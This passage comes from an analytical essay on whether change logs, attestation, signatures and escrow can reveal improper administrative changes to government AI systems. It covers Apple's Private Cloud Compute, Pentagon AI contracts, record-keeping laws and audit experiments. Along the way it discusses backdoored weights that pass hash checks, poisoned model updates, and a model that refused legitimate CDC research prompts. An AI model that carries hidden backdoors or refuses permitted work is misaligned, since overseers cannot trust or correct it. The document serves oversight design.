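In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) had to work backwards from compiled code to learn how Apple's devices use the service, because PCC does not have reproducible builds. They also found that the live servers behaved differently from the published source code. Each request carries a token showing that the device is allowed to use PCC. In the source code, the server checks the token's signature, but the live servers still answered when the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros.

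This did not let strangers into the service, because each request also needed a second, valid token. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that the signature check existed but did not seem to be active, and they did not establish why. A reader of the source code would have believed that the servers were checking those signatures.

Attestation hardware can also fail. Trail of Bits notes that secure processors and AI chips have had flaws that let attackers extract protected information. An attacker who extracts the key that signs attestations can make an altered server look genuine to every phone, while the log appears to be in perfect order. In a government data centre, the government has the best opportunity to attempt this because it owns the building and the machines.

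### Are model weights and prompts covered?

Apple promised to log the measurements of "all code running on PCC". An AI model's behaviour depends at least as much on its weights and instructions, which are usually stored as data. Apple says its model files have the same integrity protection as its code, which should stop anyone from altering them on a server. But it did not promise a public log entry for each new set of weights, and integrity protection does not let outsiders see when Apple replaces a file.

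Apple's research tools give outside researchers "demonstration models" instead of the production model. Dittmar and colleagues built their own way to send questions to the production model, and concluded from its answers that Apple had used the same model from December 2025 to early March 2026, although it had announced a new one in January. Testing answers can reveal a large change, but it could easily miss a hidden instruction that applies only to one subject.

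It is harder to tell whether the log covers prompts. In Apple's original description, the user's device sends the prompt and names the model it wants, so some of the instructions may come from the device. But the contents list that ConductAtlas captured in July 2026 also has an entry for settings and files that Apple can use "to manage node behavior during boot sessions", that is, without restarting a server on new software. If a standing instruction or a filter's list of forbidden words were in such a file, Apple might be able to change it without adding a new release to the log.

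The table compares PCC's public promises with the eight kinds of administrative change.

| Kind of change | Would PCC's public log reveal it? |
|---|---|
| New weights | Apple protects the files but has not promised to log each new version |
| Fine-tuning | The same, since it produces new weights |
| System prompt | Yes if it is part of the code, otherwise unclear |
| Filters | Yes for the program that filters, unclear for its settings |
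| Tools | Yes for new code on the server, unclear for tools that a setting turns on |
| User rights | No, since separate servers decide which devices may use PCC |
| Routing | No, since the equipment that assigns requests is outside the protected part, although it does not know who sent them |
| Monitoring | Yes for the program that produces logs, unclear for its settings |

PCC's log therefore covers code well, but it is unclear whether it covers much of what would matter most in a government system. The uncertainty comes mostly from what Apple chose to promise, and Apple could remove it without new technology. A server can hash a weights file or a system prompt as easily as a program and include the hash in its attestation, and devices can refuse to send work to the server if that hash is not in the log. A prompt that changes with every request is harder to cover, because the server would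 have to attest to the program that assembles it and to every source of text that program uses.

### What a model's hash does and does not prove

Suppose Apple or a government did log the hash of every model. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptographic methods for AI, give a useful way to think about what this would achieve. They separate the question of whether a particular program produced an output from the question of whether that program does what people want. Attestation addresses the first, which they call *computational integrity*:

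Output = Program(Input)

For a language model, the program includes the weights. If a server attests to the hash of its weights and the hardware is sound, an auditor can be confident that those weights produced the answer, and will catch an insider who swaps in a different model. If safety testers examined a model in March and the server attests to the same hash in June, they know the agency is still using the weights they tested.

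The auditor cannot learn from the hash how those weights behave. If somebody planted a backdoor during training, it is already in the weights when the developer computes the hash, so the compromised model will pass every later comparison. The log would then show only that the agency had used the same model all year.

Comparing two hashes also does not show how much a model has changed. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which usually changes its answers only slightly, but the new hash differs from the old one as much as an unrelated model's hash would. An overseer who sees a new hash knows that something has changed, but needs the rest of the log entry or new tests to find out what.

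### Signatures and training records

A signature also identifies who vouches for a model. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a standard way to sign model files, provided by the Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Sigstore, another open project, issues credentials for signing and records signatures in a public log. With both, an agency could verify that a model came from its usual vendor and that nobody had altered it on the way. An insider at the vendor who is entitled to sign could still sign a compromised model, but doing so would leave a public record.

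A signature on a finished model tells nobody how the vendor made it. Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas to record that history:

1. Software attached to the training system hashes every dataset and model that goes in.
2. The training runs in a part of the processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter.
3. When a step ends, the software hashes the result and signs a record of the inputs, the operation and the output. The record includes hashes of the records for the inputs, so that each model has a chain leading back to its original data.
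4. An append-only Merkle tree stores the records, using an extended version of Sigstore's log.
5. Before anyone uses the model, a verifier checks its hash and signatures and follows the chain back as far as its policy requires.

Atlas's developers tested this while fine-tuning BERT, a language model far smaller than today's chatbots, and a model that ranks search results. Recording added less than 8% overhead to training. That is encouraging, but the developers call their performance tests preliminary. Leading models are trained on thousands of machines, and Atlas did not yet support training across many machines. Hardware protection for AI chips was also still incomplete.

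Atlas would help most with retraining, the kind of change that a simple log handles worst. Its record would show which examples the developer used and whether anyone had skipped an approved step. Atlas would not detect a poisoned dataset, but if investigators found one by other means, they could trace every model descended from it. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the log's operator, the verifiers and the hardware are trustworthy, and they leave out physical attacks. A government could not safely assume that its own log operator is trustworthy, so an Atlas log would need outside witnesses too.

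### Recorded tests and escrowed copies

In 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a way to link a model's identity to the safety tests that justified its release. Companies publish test results under a name such as "Model 4.5", but outsiders cannot tell whether the Model 4.5 they use tomorrow is the one the company tested, or whether the published transcript of the tests is complete.

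Under Tang's proposal, the name of each deployed version would include a hash. The operator would also make answers repeatable, so that an outsider who asked the same question under the same conditions could expect the same words. Chatbots normally choose words partly at random, which makes it hard to tell whether a different answer comes from an altered model or from chance. Safety tests would run inside attested hardware that records the full transcripts and the hashes of the inputs. This would stop a company from publishing the good results of a test run and quietly leaving out the bad ones, although it could still design tests that were too easy.

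The company would also place an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance, for instance once public models were more capable than it in every risk area the tests covered. Until then, the company could show that the escrowed model had produced a particular answer by using *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the secret behind it.

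Escrow would preserve the model itself, which hashes and signatures cannot do. Investigators could later test it for a secret loyalty with methods that did not exist when it was in service. Tang's release schedule suits a company that wants to protect its commercial secrets, but a court investigating a possible coup would need the copy within days, so it would need the power to open the escrow early. The copy would also have to be kept where the suspects could not reach it.

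## Government AI today: Pentagon contracts, public registers and logging duties

Apple decided for itself what its public log would cover. When a government buys AI from a company, the contract determines who may alter the system, and general laws determine what officials must record about it. During 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts for AI on its classified networks. The contracts differ on who controls the filters, and their public parts include very little about who records changes to them.

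### Who controls the filters

In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The Next Web describes the agreement as an extension of an existing contract. The agreement lets the Pentagon connect to Google's software on *air-gapped* networks, which are cut off from the public internet and are used for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting.

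The full text of Google's Pentagon deal is not public. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* repeats the main terms first reported by the news site The Information. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Another sentence advises against using the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that legal experts see no enforceable obligation in that sentence. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, thinks Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

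OpenAI signed its agreement two months earlier, on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims "full discretion" over the company's *safety stack*, the filters and other checks around the model. The Pentagon uses the models through a cloud service, where OpenAI runs and updates the filters itself and has security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI also promises not to supply models without safety training. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and the company has published only excerpts. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* treats Google's terms as more permissive than OpenAI's. Bullock agrees, but cautions that the unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may weaken its assurances.

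According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the military had also issued contracts to other suppliers by 1 May. These covered Impact Levels 6 and 7, the military's categories for systems that hold classified information, but it was unclear which AI products some of the contracts included.

A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit has produced more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that OpenAI's February amendment contains a fully redacted section called "System Oversight". Any requirement to log changes may well be in that section. The Google and xAI documents contain no such section, but this proves little because the Pentagon had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

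One of the released papers calls for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed to its reporters that the paper was the signed contract, told them hours later to disregard the confirmation, and said days later that it was not the final version. OpenAI says the wording came from a draft it had rejected. A separate document shows that the company agreed on 6 February to a contract amendment with the same version number.

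OpenAI may be entirely right about this, but the government's lawyers could not immediately say which version of a contract worth up to $200 million was in force, and outsiders still can't check their final answer. If both parties had published a hash of the signed text in February, the Pentagon could now prove which version they signed, as long as a judge or inspector could see the original. The public copy could still have every sensitive line blacked out.

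### The case for these terms, and the case against

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon mainly argues that an elected government and its officers should decide on military operations, within the law, and that no supplier should be able to overrule them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had proposed that the department call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander would understandably dislike having to ask a supplier for permission.

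Agencies can also have ordinary reasons to want looser filters. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Filters meant for the public can easily hinder people who study dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nobody seems to have thought the change improper.

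The government's argument also has some merit as a way to prevent seizures of power. Company executives are among the people who might misuse these systems, and a contract that lets a supplier alter filters at its own discretion gives them the opportunity. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has also called avoiding dependence on a single vendor a priority, according to Tom's Hardware.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal and called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made a similar complaint to ClearanceJobs and added that Google cannot see how the Pentagon uses its AI on a classified network. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the state is obliged to make decisions about targets and guardrails in war, and that private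 firms shouldn't make them.

Goodwin and Salem (2026) make a broader criticism in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* They argue that as AI takes over more decisions, the way an agency configures it becomes the real policy. To change a regulation, an agency usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments, and career civil servants do much of the work. It can change an AI's configuration through a contract, without public notice. Goodwin and Salem point out that a career official's disclosure set off the first impeachment of Donald Trump, over military aid to Ukraine. When fewer officials are involved, there are fewer people who might notice an unlawful order and report it.

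I find the word "lawful" the weakest part of these contracts as a protection against a coup.

The leader who orders an improper change will usually claim that it is legal, and the officials who carry it out may have no quick way to get a court ruling. A record of the change would at least give a court something to rule on later.

### Who would hold the record of an adjusted filter

Suppose the Pentagon asks Google to remove a filter that blocks planning for operations against American civilians. Google's engineers prepare new settings, and someone with clearance installs them on the classified network. Google should have a record of what it prepared, and the department should have a record of the request and the installation. The public terms don't require either party to keep such a record, show it to anyone else or protect it against editing. Under OpenAI's terms, the company could change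 a filter on its own initiative, and its log might then be the only record.

The clearest public evidence about a working system concerns Claude and comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies on a declaration by Anthropic that the government did not rebut. The department has used versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. After delivering a model to the department or its main contractor, Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut down that copy, or see the prompts. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

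Each new version of Claude completely replaces the old one. Before each replacement, cloud companies and the department test the new model by comparing its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Their test reports and Anthropic's delivery records would give investigators two sources on any change of weights. The department may hold the only record of a new system prompt or a change to a user's permissions inside the military network.

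Many agencies also use a model through an intermediary. Goodwin and Salem note that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon offer Claude within their own products. An agency that logs changes to its office assistant might therefore miss a change of the underlying model, unless the intermediary has to report it.

Only people with clearance could read these records while they remain classified. Those people might include the department's inspector general, members of the relevant congressional committees and a judge, but each would first have to know that the records existed. The public would have to do what The Intercept did, which required a lawsuit and produced many pages of redactions.

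Privacy terms can remove another kind of evidence. Commercial AI services often keep prompts and answers for a limited time, commonly up to 30 days, so that staff can investigate abuse. Under *zero data retention*, the vendor discards them once the system has answered. Customers have good reasons to want this, particularly if their prompts contain secrets. But it removes the vendor's evidence of what a filter let through, though not its record of which filter was in use. If a system refused a request on Monday and granted the same request on Tuesday, stored conversations would show that something had changed, even if nobody had logged the change. With zero retention at the vendor, that evidence survives only if the agency keeps it.

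### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic would not drop its contractual bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

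The arguments in both courts were mainly about administrative changes. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that the company might deliver a poisoned update. The appeals court's majority accepted the concern about updates, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber". The California court responded to the same concern by noting that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and it saw no reason to suspect Anthropic.

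A vendor's signed training records, of the kind Atlas produces, would give both sides better evidence about an update than they had in court.

### What the EU AI Act makes governments record

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on record-keeping for AI. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in policing, border control, welfare, the courts and elections. An assistant that only summarises a ministry's correspondence may not count as high-risk, even if the minister relies on the summaries every day.

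Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. For systems that identify people from a distance, such as facial recognition, the logs must also record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Otherwise, the Act does not specify most of what the logs must contain. A provider could reasonably log every new system prompt, or decide that records of inputs and errors are enough.

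The *deployer*, here the government body using the system, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The provider has a similar duty. Six months is far longer than the five days Vodafone kept its command log, but the first wrongful certificate for 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed for 18 months. The Act doesn't require hashes, witnesses or copies held elsewhere, so an administrator who controls the log server could rewrite an entry without leaving a trace.

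The provider's technical documentation comes closer to a change log. It must describe the relevant changes to the system during its life, and the provider must keep it for ten years and show it to regulators on request. However, the provider writes this documentation itself and does not have to make it public.

A change counts as a *substantial modification* under the Act if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A government body that makes such a change to a system it bought legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

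An immigration office could edit the system prompt of a tool for assessing asylum claims, adding an instruction to distrust applicants from one country. This could well be a substantial modification, because it may affect the tool's accuracy and its risk of discrimination. But the office itself would have to recognise it as one, and an official who wanted to hide the change could call it a routine adjustment. Even if the office did recognise it, for most high-risk systems outside biometrics the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

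The Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems. Providers must register most of them before they go on the market or into service, and public bodies must register their use. Entries include the system's purpose and whether it is still in use, and those responsible must keep them up to date. A new filter or prompt would not normally require a new entry. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section with fewer details. Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read that section, so journalists and the people affected could not use its entries to ask questions.

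The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service's system is also used for ordinary policing, the Act applies to it. A government that wanted secrecy would therefore have a reason to describe a system as serving only national security.

Few of these duties apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make certain systems already in service comply. For now, an EU government can change most of its AI systems without creating a record under these provisions.

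### American inventories and records law

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. Donald Trump introduced the requirement by executive order during his first term, and Congress later wrote it into law (Langevin, *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency*, 2025). By the end of 2024, these inventories contained more than 1,700 uses, about three times as many as a year earlier. Each entry describes the system's purpose, its outputs and which part of the agency is responsible. Agencies must add details of testing and human oversight if the system affects people's rights or safety.

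The public has learned from the inventories about systems it otherwise would not have known about. Langevin's example is a model that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to spot fraudulent attempts to redirect benefit payments. A mistake by the model could delay a veteran's money. The Department of Homeland Security listed 29 high-risk systems and described safeguards for 24 of them. An annual entry can show that a system exists, and comparing two years may show that its purpose has changed, but the entries will hardly ever show a temporary change, such as a prompt altered in March and restored in April.

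The White House's guidance does not require the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies to list their AI systems individually in the inventories, and it lets other agencies withhold sensitive ones. The largest gap in the inventories is therefore defense and intelligence systems, including those supplied under the contracts for classified networks.

The Federal Records Act, a much older law, comes closer to requiring a change log. It obliges agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions, and forbids them to destroy records without the National Archives' approval. The Archives' general schedule for technology records covers documents used to request, authorise and carry out changes to computer systems. Agencies should keep these until five years after the system is replaced or shut down. A written request to Google for a looser filter and the approval of that request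 would presumably both count as federal records.

The law does little to specify how quickly officials must file such a record, and the agency itself holds it. If someone destroys records unlawfully, the head of the agency is supposed to notify the National Archives. This safeguard is weak if the head of the agency ordered the destruction. A request made by telephone may leave no record. A vendor's internal engineering log may not be a federal record unless the contract makes it one.

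A US executive order on cybersecurity from May 2021 called for agencies to protect their system logs cryptographically and regularly check them against the hashes. This would catch an intruder who edited a log but could not reach the hashes. An administrator with access to both could edit the log and recompute the hashes, as in the eight-entry example, because the order did not require an outside body to hold a copy. For an agency that already follows the order, sending each day's hash to someone it does not control would be a small extra step.

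Congress could impose such a step on the military through the annual defence authorisation bill. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to write an AI security policy that addresses threats such as model tampering. In spring 2026, shortly before committees took up the next bill, Axios described campaigns for better testing before deployment and for a rule giving human operators at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's proposal. Neither proposal would create a record of changes made after a system passed its tests.

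### The British and Dutch registers

Since February 2024, British government departments have been required to describe their algorithms in public records that follow a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The register had only 33 records in January 2025, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by parliament's Public Accounts Committee. It has grown since, but it started so slowly that a system's absence from it is no reason to assume the system does not exist.

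The Netherlands also has a public algorithm register, which opened in December 2022 and covers municipalities as well as ministries. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems. About 5% of these, roughly 22, were in the register. Registration was not a general legal duty at the time. Take-up was similarly low for Estonia's data tracker, which was also voluntary, though some of the Dutch systems were only experiments.

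The Court of Audit asked organisations what they used and compared their answers with what they had published, which was a useful check for completeness. An auditor could do the same for changes by asking vendors how many new versions and filter settings they had delivered to each agency.

Both registers describe a system in plain language, and officials can update the description when it changes. Neither is a running record of administrative changes. Public entries are fairly hard to change unnoticed because journalists and web archives can keep copies, but someone has to save the old text before the edit.

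| Record | Does it cover changes? | How soon? | Could the operator rewrite it unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU logs for high-risk systems | Some, depending on what the provider logs | Automatically, once the duty applies | Yes, since no outside copy is required |
| EU technical documentation | Relevant changes to the system | No fixed deadline | Yes, unless a regulator already has a copy |
| EU database | Mainly existence, purpose and status | Before use, then when someone updates it | Difficult for public entries, easier for non-public ones |
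| US inventories | Mainly existence and purpose | Once a year | Difficult after publication |
| US federal records | Yes, including requests and approvals | No fixed deadline | Yes, if the agency controls every copy |
| UK register | Mainly existence and description | When the department publishes or updates | Difficult after publication |
| Dutch register | Mainly existence and description | When the organisation publishes or updates | Difficult after publication |

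The records that would contain the most useful entries are the easiest to alter. Public records are better protected but rarely mention individual changes.

### The December 2026 company audits

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and follow an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

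These audits could help with changes made at the vendor. An auditor might check who approved a new model, whether anyone skipped a review, and whether the company delivered the version it tested.

As reported, the commitments concern the companies' own controls and place no duty on the agencies that use their models. With the right clearance, an auditor at Google could perhaps find the engineering record of a filter that the Pentagon had asked to change, but would have no evident right to inspect what military administrators did afterwards on the classified network. The White House also set the scheme's deadlines, so it would be unwise to count on these auditors to expose an improper White House order.

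## Whether being recorded deters officials: the experiments

A change log may deter officials who expect it to expose them, but nobody appears to have tested this on administrators of government AI systems. The closest evidence comes from field studies of other people whose work leaves a record, such as mayors who spend federal money and hospital staff who open patients' files.

### Road building in Indonesia

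*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages in East and Central Java that, in 2003, were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of being checked by the government's audit agency. Olken raised that chance to 100% in 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict because officials talk to their neighbours and might otherwise have expected an audit too. These villages learned of the audit after the programme had allocated the money but before construction began.

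To measure theft, engineers who worked separately from the auditors dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors checked local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken compared each road's estimated cost with the village's accounts. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost when nobody steals any.

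About 28% of the spending on the main items was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with 19% where officials expected an audit. Estimates of the reduction range from five to nine percentage points depending on the statistical method, and Olken settles on about eight. The reduction was not significantly different in villages that the auditors visited only after construction, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any correction the auditors ordered.

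Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors found fault in 90% of the villages, but usually with paperwork, such as a missing receipt, which would not support a prosecution. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. Officials had more reason to fear the open village meeting at which the auditors read out their findings. Audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken's estimates imply that missing spending in those villages would have fallen to about 6%.

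Some officials seem to have switched to favours that the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others. Olken considers nepotism the more likely explanation, but cannot rule out that officials wanted workers they could trust. An administrator who knew that a change log covered system prompts but not routing could similarly make improper changes to the routing instead.

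Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. In some villages, hundreds of households received invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, in some cases with an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, but average missing spending fell only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. The invitations reduced missing wages, which the workers had a personal reason to check, but had no effect on missing materials. Estonia's data tracker relies on the same personal interest. Few citizens would have a comparable reason to read the changes to a ministry's AI system, so reviewing its log probably needs to be someone's job.

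### Random audits in Brazil

Since 2003 Brazil has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks checking how the municipality used federal money, and the audit agency publishes the report online. By February 2015 the lottery had picked 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) used these repeat audits to compare municipalities facing their first audit with those audited before.

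The auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before. This is a much smaller reduction than in Indonesia, where missing money fell by about 30%. But Olken compared a certain audit with an unlikely one, whereas every Brazilian mayor had the same chance of being audited in the next lottery. The Brazilian groups differed only in their past experience of audits, which apparently made some mayors take the risk more seriously.

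An audit also made later legal action (a police crackdown on political corruption or the conviction of a mayor) about 20% more likely. That is roughly 30 extra cases, mostly in municipalities with their own judicial district. Avis and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model of mayors' decisions and attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences. The percentage depends on the model's assumptions, and the simpler comparisons that support it are imprecise. The researchers found no sign that mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better, though they could not rule it out.

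News of audits also reduced corruption in neighbouring municipalities. Avis and colleagues found that each additional audit of a neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television. They found no such effect in municipalities without local media.

In a study from Puerto Rico, audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect faded in later rounds. Politicians there could anticipate the audits, while those in Brazil could not. This difference is a reason for overseers of a change log to keep some checks unannounced.

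### Warnings to hospital staff

The closest match to a change log is a hospital's record of who has opened which patient's file. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom a large academic medical centre's monitoring system had caught opening records without authority between January and July 2018. About half, chosen at random, received an email the same night saying that the centre had identified them as having opened a record without a known work reason, and that unauthorised access violated privacy. The others received nothing.

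Of the 219 employees who got the email, 4 (2%) committed another violation, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who did not get it. Those 90 employees committed 326 further violations, nearly all involving the same patient as before.

The centre logged both groups in the same way and its software flagged both, so the large difference came from telling people that someone had noticed. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, but the employees presumably did not know that and may have feared for their jobs.

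The trial covered a single hospital, and because everyone in it had already broken the rules once, the results cannot show whether logging prevents a first offence. The monitoring system would also have missed a warned employee who asked an authorised colleague to look instead. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The article is careless in places. Its subtitle calls the trial "nonrandomized" although the text describes random selection, and its statistics section mentions hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seem to belong to a different article. Still, the gap between 2% and 40% is too wide for the choice of statistical test to matter.

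### Body cameras in Washington

Police body cameras also create a record, and many people expected them to restrain officers. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock tested this with 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. They randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of the officers and followed both groups for at least seven months.

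Officers with cameras reported an estimated 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year than those without. The standard error was 87, so the true effect could easily be zero or a reduction. The effects on complaints and arrests were also too small to distinguish from chance. The officers with cameras did use them, each uploading about 665 videos per year.

Officers from the two groups often answered calls together, which could have hidden an effect, but Yokum and colleagues saw no change in either group after the cameras arrived. They also suggest that bystanders' phones and street cameras may already have had any effect that being filmed has on officers. The figures on use of force came from the officers' own reports.

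A newer review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), gives a slightly more hopeful picture. It combined 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them on body cameras. Use of force was 11% lower and complaints were 18% lower after the reforms, but neither result was statistically significant. The review suggests that camera studies may have mixed results because officers can decide when to switch the camera on, which can leave the record incomplete.

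Another possible reason is that nobody watches most of the footage, as NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reports. The Washington trial varied who wore a camera but not how much video supervisors watched, so it cannot show whether more watching would have helped.

Some police departments have since bought software to review body-camera footage. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports randomised trials at the police department in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. A program called Truleo rated officers' language from transcripts of their videos. In Aurora, which was under a consent decree, a legally binding agreement to reform, substandard conduct fell significantly. In Richland County, which had no such outside oversight, deputies had more conversations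 that the software rated highly professional. According to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*, profanity, insults and threats fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers, but the city let the contract lapse before the results came out.

According to NHPR, some officers told the researchers that they were adjusting their behaviour to score well in the program, which gave points for explanations longer than 25 words. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports mixed results from a smaller randomised trial in two Arizona departments. Use of force fell significantly in one, but the combined evidence weakened after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

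### Readers, warnings and penalties

| People recorded | Who read the record | What they knew | Penalty they could expect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian village officials | Government auditors | An audit was certain | Public shame, a lost election | Missing money down by about 8 percentage points |
| Brazilian mayors | Auditors, prosecutors and local media | They or a neighbour had been through an audit | Police action or conviction | Corruption down by about 8% |
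| Hospital staff who got an email | Monitoring software | The hospital had noticed | Discipline | 2% did it again |
| Hospital staff who got no email | Monitoring software | Nothing new | Discipline, if they thought anyone would notice | 40% did it again |
| Washington police officers | The trial did not vary this | They were filming | Discipline, if anyone watched | No detectable change |

In the successful cases, someone read the record, the people recorded knew this, and they had reason to expect a penalty. The settings differ in many other ways, so the table cannot prove that these three conditions explain the results. The hospital trial is the best evidence that it matters whether people know someone reads the record, because the email was the only difference between the groups. The Council on Criminal Justice similarly judges that body cameras can reduce complaints if the police agency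 has strong supervision and oversight.

Tamper-evidence stops an administrator from escaping a penalty by editing the record before anyone reads it, but it provides none of the three conditions. Like the hospital, overseers could email an administrator the day an entry appears without proper approval, at almost no cost.

### Why a seizure of power is different

A mayor who steals successfully is still subject to the same courts afterward, but someone who successfully seizes power may control them. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the difference.

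Suppose a leader thinks an attempt to seize power will succeed with probability q. Success brings a prize worth V, failure brings a penalty F, and doing nothing is worth zero. The attempt looks worthwhile if

qV > (1 − q)F

or, rearranged, if q is greater than F / (V + F). The penalty counts only in proportion to the chance of failure, because a winner escapes it.

| q | V | F | Expected gain, qV | Expected penalty, (1 − q)F | Attempt? |
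|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | Breaks even |
| 0.3 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 35 | No |
| 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 90 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 100 | 500 | 90 | 50 | Yes |

A leader with a 50% chance of success breaks even if the penalty doubles, but gives up if that chance falls to 30%. A leader who is 90% sure of winning would still make the attempt if the penalty rose tenfold, and would be deterred only if the penalty, F, exceeded 900.

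A change log probably adds little to F for the leader, because most countries already punish a failed coup severely and it is usually obvious who led it. The log can do more by lowering q, if overseers learn of an improper change early enough to reverse it or warn its intended targets.

The calculation for petty abuse is different. A hospital employee who looks up a neighbour's file gets the information whether or not a penalty follows. If the information is worth v, the penalty is F and the chance of punishment is p, the employee will look if v > pF. With v at 1 and F at 50, a 1% chance of punishment makes the expected penalty 0.5, so the employee looks. If an email raises the perceived chance to 50%, the expected penalty is 25 and the employee stops. Because the employee gains no power over whoever imposes the penalty, more detection deters more misuse. The experiments therefore support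 using a log against ordinary misuse of a government AI system much more strongly than against a coup.

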